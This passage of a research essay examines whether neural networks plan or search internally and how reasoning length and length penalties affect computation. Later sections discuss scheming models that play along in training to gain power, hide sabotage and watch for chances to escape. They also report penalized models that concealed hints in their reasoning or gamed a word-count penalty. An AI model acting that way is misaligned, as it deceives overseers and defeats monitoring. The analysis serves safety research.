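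| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, in several places at once. They improved when the network had to wait a few turns before moving. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel search from both ends.

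However, a plan is not necessarily the product of a search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. They found a plan that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they did not find a value attached to each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time did not track the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

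A year later, the same group looked at the weights and found much of what had been missing. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe a mechanism with three parts:

- Some weights extend a route by a square or more at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target.
- Obstacles create negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it, so that an alternative can take its place.
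- Where two routes compete for a box, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Clearing the parts of the network's memory that hold the routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other parts lowered it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that goal-directed mesa-optimizers exist. They also found a harmless difference between the training reward, which penalizes every step, and the network's internal values, which do not depend on route length. The network still tends to take short routes because these usually connect first.

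This network reuses its weights in every round, so it needs few weights to store a search routine. This reuse may not be essential, though, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

### Rhymes and regression

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, internal features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before it began the second. Suppressing one of these words and inserting another changed how the second line ended, but only when the researchers intervened at the end of the first line.

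Later studies suggest that this kind of planning is limited. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change a coming rhyme in many models. But steering adds an outside signal, so it can work even where a model does not normally store its plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui instead swapped naturally occurring internal values. They could read the coming rhyme in all three model families they tested, but only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model relied on it.

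*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which the representation of a planned word must also shape the words that lead up to it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, for example by writing "an" instead of "a" because the planned next word was "accountant". Even large models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets. None of this requires a search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, because a model can settle on a rhyme by association, without evaluating alternative lines.

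Another candidate for optimization inside a transformer is regression from examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers that follow the rule y = wx, and the model has to predict y for a new x. It could start from a guess for w and improve it by gradient descent:

new w = w + η Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the examples. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and a first guess of 0, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the true value of 2. Each update is a sum over positions, which attention can compute in one layer, so a stack of four layers could perform these four updates.

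According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers perform regression in context and therefore count as mesa-optimizers. If so, layers can run a serial optimization that has its own objective. But that objective is to fit a line, and the process doesn't choose actions to bring about an outcome.

### A search with little serial depth

Only some kinds of search are inherently serial, but the argument treats all search that way. In a game where every position offers three moves, a network that looks four moves ahead faces 3⁴ = 81 possible final positions. A program that performs one operation at a time has to generate 120 positions, score the 81 final ones and make 40 three-way comparisons, for a total of 241 operations.

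A wide network can do the same work in nine rounds. The first four generate 3, 9, 27 and then 81 positions, each set all at once. The fifth scores all 81. The last four combine the scores into 27, then 9, 3 and 1. If the network moves first, these rounds take the lowest of each three scores for the opponent's moves and the highest for its own. If the 81 positions are already available, the network needs only the last five rounds.

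| Moves ahead | Final positions | Operations one at a time | Parallel rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 81 | 241 | 9 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 19,681 | 17 |
| 16 | 43,046,721 | 129,140,161 | 33 |

Serial depth grows in proportion to the number of moves, while total computation roughly triples with each additional move. A bias towards low total computation would therefore discourage a four-move search strongly, and a bias towards low serial depth would discourage it only slightly.

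Searching from both ends reduces the work further. In a puzzle with a known goal and three possible moves at each step, forward or backward, a search can find a four-move route by going two moves forward from the start and two back from the goal. This produces 9 + 9 = 18 end points instead of 81. The Sokoban network also extends its routes in both directions.

Other kinds of search are harder to run in parallel. A chess engine's tree search uses the results so far to decide which position to examine next. If it examines 1,000 positions one after another with a 15-layer network, its longest chain of dependent steps runs through 15,000 layers.

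### State tracking has nothing to choose between

The evidence for a preference for parallel algorithms comes largely from state-tracking tasks, where a network could not have shown search. For example, a starting order of objects and a list of swaps determine a single correct final order, so there are no candidate actions to generate and no goal to judge them by. The same is true of parity, gridworlds and chains of arithmetic.

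Finding a path is closer to search because it involves a destination, but the network in Brinkmann and colleagues' task didn't need to compare routes. The paths run through a tree, where each point has exactly one way up to the root, so the network could find the correct path by working up from the destination.

Shortcuts in state tracking could still be indirect evidence about search if they revealed a general bias against serial depth. That bias would matter only where search needs more depth than heuristics that perform equally well, and the evidence for such a bias is weak. The network that Lin and colleagues trained on arithmetic in calculation order worked step by step, although it could have used a shallower solution. Brinkmann and colleagues' network did the same on short paths.

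Even a strong general bias toward shortcuts would not settle whether networks learn internal search, because accuracy also affects which method they learn. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve, so shallow pattern recognition was less likely to be enough to solve them.

### Pursuing a goal without searching

The argument also wrongly assumes that a system without search has no goals to worry about. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gives a counterexample. Developers train a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and reward it for getting out. They then test it on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that has learned to reach the arrow will competently navigate to the wrong place. During training, it would have behaved the same way as a model that had learned to find the exit.

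Hubinger is concerned with models that search, but a set of learned rules could produce the same behaviour. A rule such as "at a junction, take the branch that leads towards the arrow" needs no plan, and enough such rules could solve many mazes. A commenter on Beren's post similarly suggests that language models, with so much training, may have learned heuristics that together produce goal-directed behaviour without searching for ways to reach any particular goal.

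Search still affects the risk. Hubinger defines optimizers by their internal search partly because he expects search to generalize well. A model that searches for routes to the arrow can find one in a maze unlike any it has seen, while a collection of rules is more likely to get stuck. If a network relies only on heuristics, its developers have less reason to fear that it will pursue the wrong goal skilfully in unfamiliar situations. But large models are trained on a vast range of situations, so unfamiliar ones may be rarer than this suggests.

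### What one forward pass is unlikely to search

Despite these objections, the number of layers still limits how many search stages a single forward pass can run when each stage depends on the last. Width is another limit. The Leela network holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers at each layer. With about 30 legal moves per position, looking four moves ahead leads to about 810,000 final positions, or more than 16 for every number in a layer. The network cannot store them all separately, so any search it performs has to concentrate on a few promising lines, and something other than search has to pick them out.

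This allows for short, selective look-ahead guided by heuristics, which fits what Jenner and colleagues and Cruz found. The claim depends on the network's size and would hold even if training did not favor speed. It also applies only within a single pass. The Sokoban network avoids this limit by carrying its plan from move to move, and a language model can avoid it by writing out its reasoning.

Learned shortcuts suggest that a network that searches may well do so in parallel, since networks that track states often learn a parallel version of a serial procedure. Researchers who look only for a program that examines one option after another could miss this kind of search. In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the Sokoban network with A\*, which expands positions one at a time, and found no match. They later found a mechanism in the weights that extends many routes at once.

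## Reasoning over many tokens and explicit prices on computation

A language model that writes out its reasoning can run a longer search than one forward pass allows. Within a pass, the last layer's results cannot reach the first layer, but each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. Writing a token therefore adds a full stack of layers to the serial depth, which is the longest chain of dependent steps.

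Suppose a model with 60 layers writes 1,000 tokens and then its answer. The longest chain runs through at most

60 × 1,000 + 60 = 60,060 layers

compared with 60 for an immediate answer. At the 82 operations per layer calculated earlier, that is about 4.9 million operations in sequence. The real figure will usually be lower because a token carries so little, about 17 bits by Vegesna and Dahal's estimate. That is plenty for the order of five objects, which has 120 possible values, but far too little for everything the last layer has computed.

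### What longer texts make possible

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of written steps changes which problems a transformer can solve. Its constructions assume idealized attention and a slightly generalized form of layer normalization.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
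| Proportional to log n | At most the problems an ordinary computer can solve with a tiny working memory (proportional to log n) |
| Proportional to n | Every finite automaton, including shuffles of five objects, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, each written token records one step of a simple computer, and attention looks up earlier tokens to recover what the computer stored. A scratchpad like the one in Liu and colleagues' work is enough to track shuffled objects.

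Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a fixed-depth transformer can compute anything a circuit with T gates can if it writes about T tokens. Intuitively, the model writes down the output of one gate at a time, so the length of the text corresponds to the circuit's size rather than its depth. Pairing reduces the circuit's depth but not the number of combinations, so a model that wrote out every combination would gain nothing from pairing.

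They also proved that a transformer with fixed numerical precision can't solve a task like parity by writing only about log n tokens. A looped transformer can simulate any automaton with about log n loops, because each loop passes on the internal values at every position, while a token passes on a single symbol. Written reasoning therefore suits step-by-step methods much better than it suits the tree.

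How much a model has to write also depends on its architecture. Steifer (2026) analysed the task of reporting one bit of a string, flipped if the string contains an odd number of ones, in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*. At fixed precision, a transformer that uses only attention has to write a text whose length grows as a power of the input's length. A model that also has one recurrent layer, of a kind found in the open model Qwen3-Next, can answer immediately.

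### Erasing the reasoning

These theorems describe what suitable weights could do. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much trained models depend on what they write. They trained four-layer transformers to track even shuffles of five objects, which can produce 60 different orders, by writing the order after every move. The networks scored 100% at every length up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written orders with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

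Networks trained to answer without writing anything could track about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. That is far more than one move per layer, so they must have used parallel shortcuts. The researchers tried to combine the two methods, but a network that wrote the order only after every few moves did no better than guessing. Too little depth cannot explain this where the gaps were short, since four layers were enough for about 30 moves. The lack of labels inside the gaps may explain it, since the networks that wrote nothing had received a label after every move in training.

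Large models also depend on their written reasoning. Replacing it with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models on math tests by 52 to 82 percentage points. Some of this loss may come from forcing a model to answer in a way it was not trained to, so a model trained to answer immediately might lose less. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The finished text usually contains the answer, so the last forward pass only has to find it.

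### When reward for correct answers is enough

A model will use written steps only if training leads it to. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) shows the conditions under which a reward for correct answers alone produces step-by-step reasoning.

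Their task gives the model the links of two separate chains of n points, along with a starting point. The model writes one point at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. It receives a reward of 1 for the end of the chain it started on and 0 for the end of the other. The reward doesn't depend on how many points the model writes, so wandering back and forth on the right chain thousands of times before reaching the end earns as much as walking straight there.

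The researchers proved their result for a simplified one-layer transformer that initially slightly prefers forward steps to backward ones. If a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end, the model learns to walk straight there, and training time grows in proportion to n². If every problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until training time is exponential in n. An untrained model that starts far away will almost certainly jump between the chains before it finishes. It is then right about half the time whatever it does, so the reward contains almost no information.

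Experiments with the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave similar results. The model had to find the value of one variable from a set of equations, and every test problem was at the highest difficulty level, 15. Its accuracy was 52.9% after training only on level 15 problems and 96.2% after training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15. Even a mixture that stopped at level 10 gave 91.6%. In 98 of 100 correct solutions to a version with a single chain of variables, the model traced the chain back from the question and then calculated the values in order.

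Ran-Milo and colleagues describe this as an implicit bias towards efficient reasoning. It resembles a speed prior, since the reward takes no account of length, but short walks are also more accurate. If a model jumps to the other chain on 1% of its steps, a 10-step walk contains no jump about 90% of the time, and a 100-step walk only 37% of the time. The reward therefore favours direct walks as long as the model still makes such jumps, and the result does not show which of two equally accurate methods training would produce. The efficient method here is also the fully sequential one, with one step per token.

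Reinforcement learning usually makes reasoning longer on realistic tasks, according to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) attributes this to the standard reward, which is the same whether a correct answer takes 50 tokens or 2,000.

### Putting a price on steps

Researchers have sometimes made computation costly on purpose. In 2016 Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time, which lets a recurrent network repeat its update several times before it moves on to the next input. The network learns when to stop, and training minimizes

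error + τ × computation

where "computation" is roughly the number of updates and τ is the price of each. PonderNet, which Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2021, gives the network a probability of stopping after each step. It then penalizes departures from a chosen distribution of stopping times, so it favours a typical amount of computation instead of always favouring less.

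In the reinforcement learning of 2025 and 2026, the price is usually on written tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest form. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

1 − γ × length

With γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.8 and one of 50 tokens gets 0.995. If γ is too high, a long correct answer can get a lower reward than a wrong one. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) avoids this by comparing each answer's length with the average for the same question and limiting the size of the penalty.

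Some methods that shorten reasoning do not charge for each token. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three approaches:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every answer at a fixed length and rewards it if it is still correct. This is a limit, like a fixed number of layers, and puts no pressure on answers that are already short enough.
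- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes departures in either direction, so an answer can also be too short.
- A group penalty, from the developers of the Kimi models, compares several answers to the same question. It adds β × (0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)) to the reward for a correct answer, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the correct answers have 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, the fractions are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the shortest gains 0.5β and the longest loses 0.5β.

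Only the group penalty is a price in the sense that a speed prior requires, because it ranks all the correct answers by length.

### What the penalties do to length and accuracy

Penalties shorten reasoning reliably, but their effect on accuracy varies. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a harsh case, in which a Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 0.005 of reward for every token. On grade-school maths, its average answer shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. On those figures, the average reward rose from

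0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

to

0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

so the model earned more by answering worse.

A more selective penalty can avoid this. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step raises the probability of the correct answer, and penalizes mainly the steps that contribute little. It reports 64.3% less text and a 5.7% improvement in accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* may explain why both outcomes occur. Across three models and several ways of controlling length, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length, so cutting text improves accuracy when the reasoning is longer than that and reduces it when the reasoning is already shorter.

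### What models leave out

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also examined how shorter reasoning differs in content. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, then tested whether the written reasoning helped other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. It became less helpful in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. For example, the base version of Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from blood glucose and answered "yes" for every patient in the diabetic range. After L1 training, it followed that rule much less reliably, although its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor. But the group penalty cut the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 65% and made it slightly more useful for prediction.

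In another test, the researchers added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. When the base version of Qwen3-8B gave the hinted answer, a monitor judged that its reasoning had ignored the hint in 6% of cases. With the tightest length target, the figure was 40%. The model still followed hints but often gave a medical argument instead of mentioning them. Hints about a user's opinions remained visible even in reasoning that was 70% shorter.

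A penalty also affects only the quantity it measures. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which models penalized for using more words learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese does not put spaces between words.

### Comparison with state tracking

If ordinary training had a comparable preference for fewer serial steps, networks with spare iterations should finish early. But Sesodia and colleagues' looped network took the longer way around its ring, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues' networks adjusted their pace to the number of iterations available. When training explicitly penalizes computation, models often cut their reasoning by more than half after brief additional training. This contrast counts against a strong speed prior in ordinary training, though only indirectly, because the tasks and models are so different.

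A length penalty also works through a different mechanism from ordinary training. The model generates short and long answers to the same question, and training compares their rewards. Ordinary training never compares runs of different depth, since a transformer always runs all its layers. A closer comparison would be to train looped networks to track shuffled objects with and without a penalty for each iteration. If the networks trained without the penalty took about as many iterations as those trained with it, that would be good evidence for a speed prior.

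Penalizing models for each token they write might also encourage parallel shortcuts. A model that combines ten moves before writing each state needs a tenth as many tokens as one that writes the state after every move. Shortcuts in models trained this way could therefore reflect the length penalty rather than a general bias of transformers.

### The extra reasoning that scheming needs

A schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* examines the argument that training selects against schemers because they have to do extra reasoning. A schemer must work out that performing well serves its own goals. It must also keep checking whether it can safely act against its developers, who may be setting traps, and hide any sabotage it carries out in the meantime. Training could select against this reasoning because it takes capacity from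 the task and so lowers the reward, or because gradient descent disfavours slow computation even when the reward is unaffected. Only the second explanation requires a speed prior.

Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters it can save by having a simpler goal. In his example, a network has 1,000 layers and performs just under 10,000 serial steps. Deciding to play along with training takes ten of them, or about 0.1% of the computation available for the task. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters, so the simpler goal saves no more than 0.0001% of them. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the saving, but that both "could easily be in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training.

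People who worry most about scheming tend to reply that the extra reasoning is easy. A capable model may need only a moment to see that playing along is useful, and good opportunities to escape may be obvious. Carlsmith finds this fairly plausible for the initial decision to play along, but less so for recognizing opportunities. He compares a schemer to someone planning a crime in a state where the police watch everyone and constantly set traps.

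The extra computation is also a smaller share of the total when a hard task already needs a lot of reasoning. Carlsmith's estimate assumes a single forward pass, and he notes that memory or parallel computation could change it. At his ratio of about ten serial steps per layer, a 60-layer model performs 600 steps per pass. If the model repeated the ten-step decision in every pass, the decision would take 1.7% of its serial steps. If it decided once and reused the conclusion throughout a 1,000-token text, the share would be about 0.0017%. For texts longer than about 17,000 tokens, the share would fall below the 0.0001% on the other side of Carlsmith's comparison. The share taken by repeated checks for opportunities would not shrink in the same way.

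A length penalty adds little to these disadvantages. With γ = 0.0001, 20 tokens of written scheming lower the reward for a correct answer by 0.002, which a rise in accuracy of about 0.2 percentage points would offset. The penalty doesn't apply to reasoning inside the forward passes, so it might remove the visible part of the scheming and leave the rest. The medical hints are a mild example, since the shortened reasoning often omitted a hint that still influenced the answer.

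### Searching across tokens

A model can also search in its written text by proposing a plan, finding a flaw and trying another. Each forward pass then has to produce only a small part of the search, which a shallow parallel circuit may be able to do. Even a strong bias against serial depth within a pass would not prevent this kind of search, so the shortcuts that transformers learn for state tracking provide little evidence about whether a reasoning model searches.

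Shortcuts matter more for how much a model can work out between one token and the next, where nobody can read its reasoning. In He and colleagues' experiments, the eight-layer networks tracked about 110 moves in a single pass, so having eight layers did not limit them to eight steps' worth of work. But work that cannot run in parallel has to appear in the text if it needs more steps than one pass provides.

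That would change if models passed internal values instead of tokens from one step to the next. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, no open model that reasons in text can perform more than about 17,000 operations in sequence before it has to write something readable. A 60-layer model that took 1,000 such hidden steps could perform about 4.9 million.
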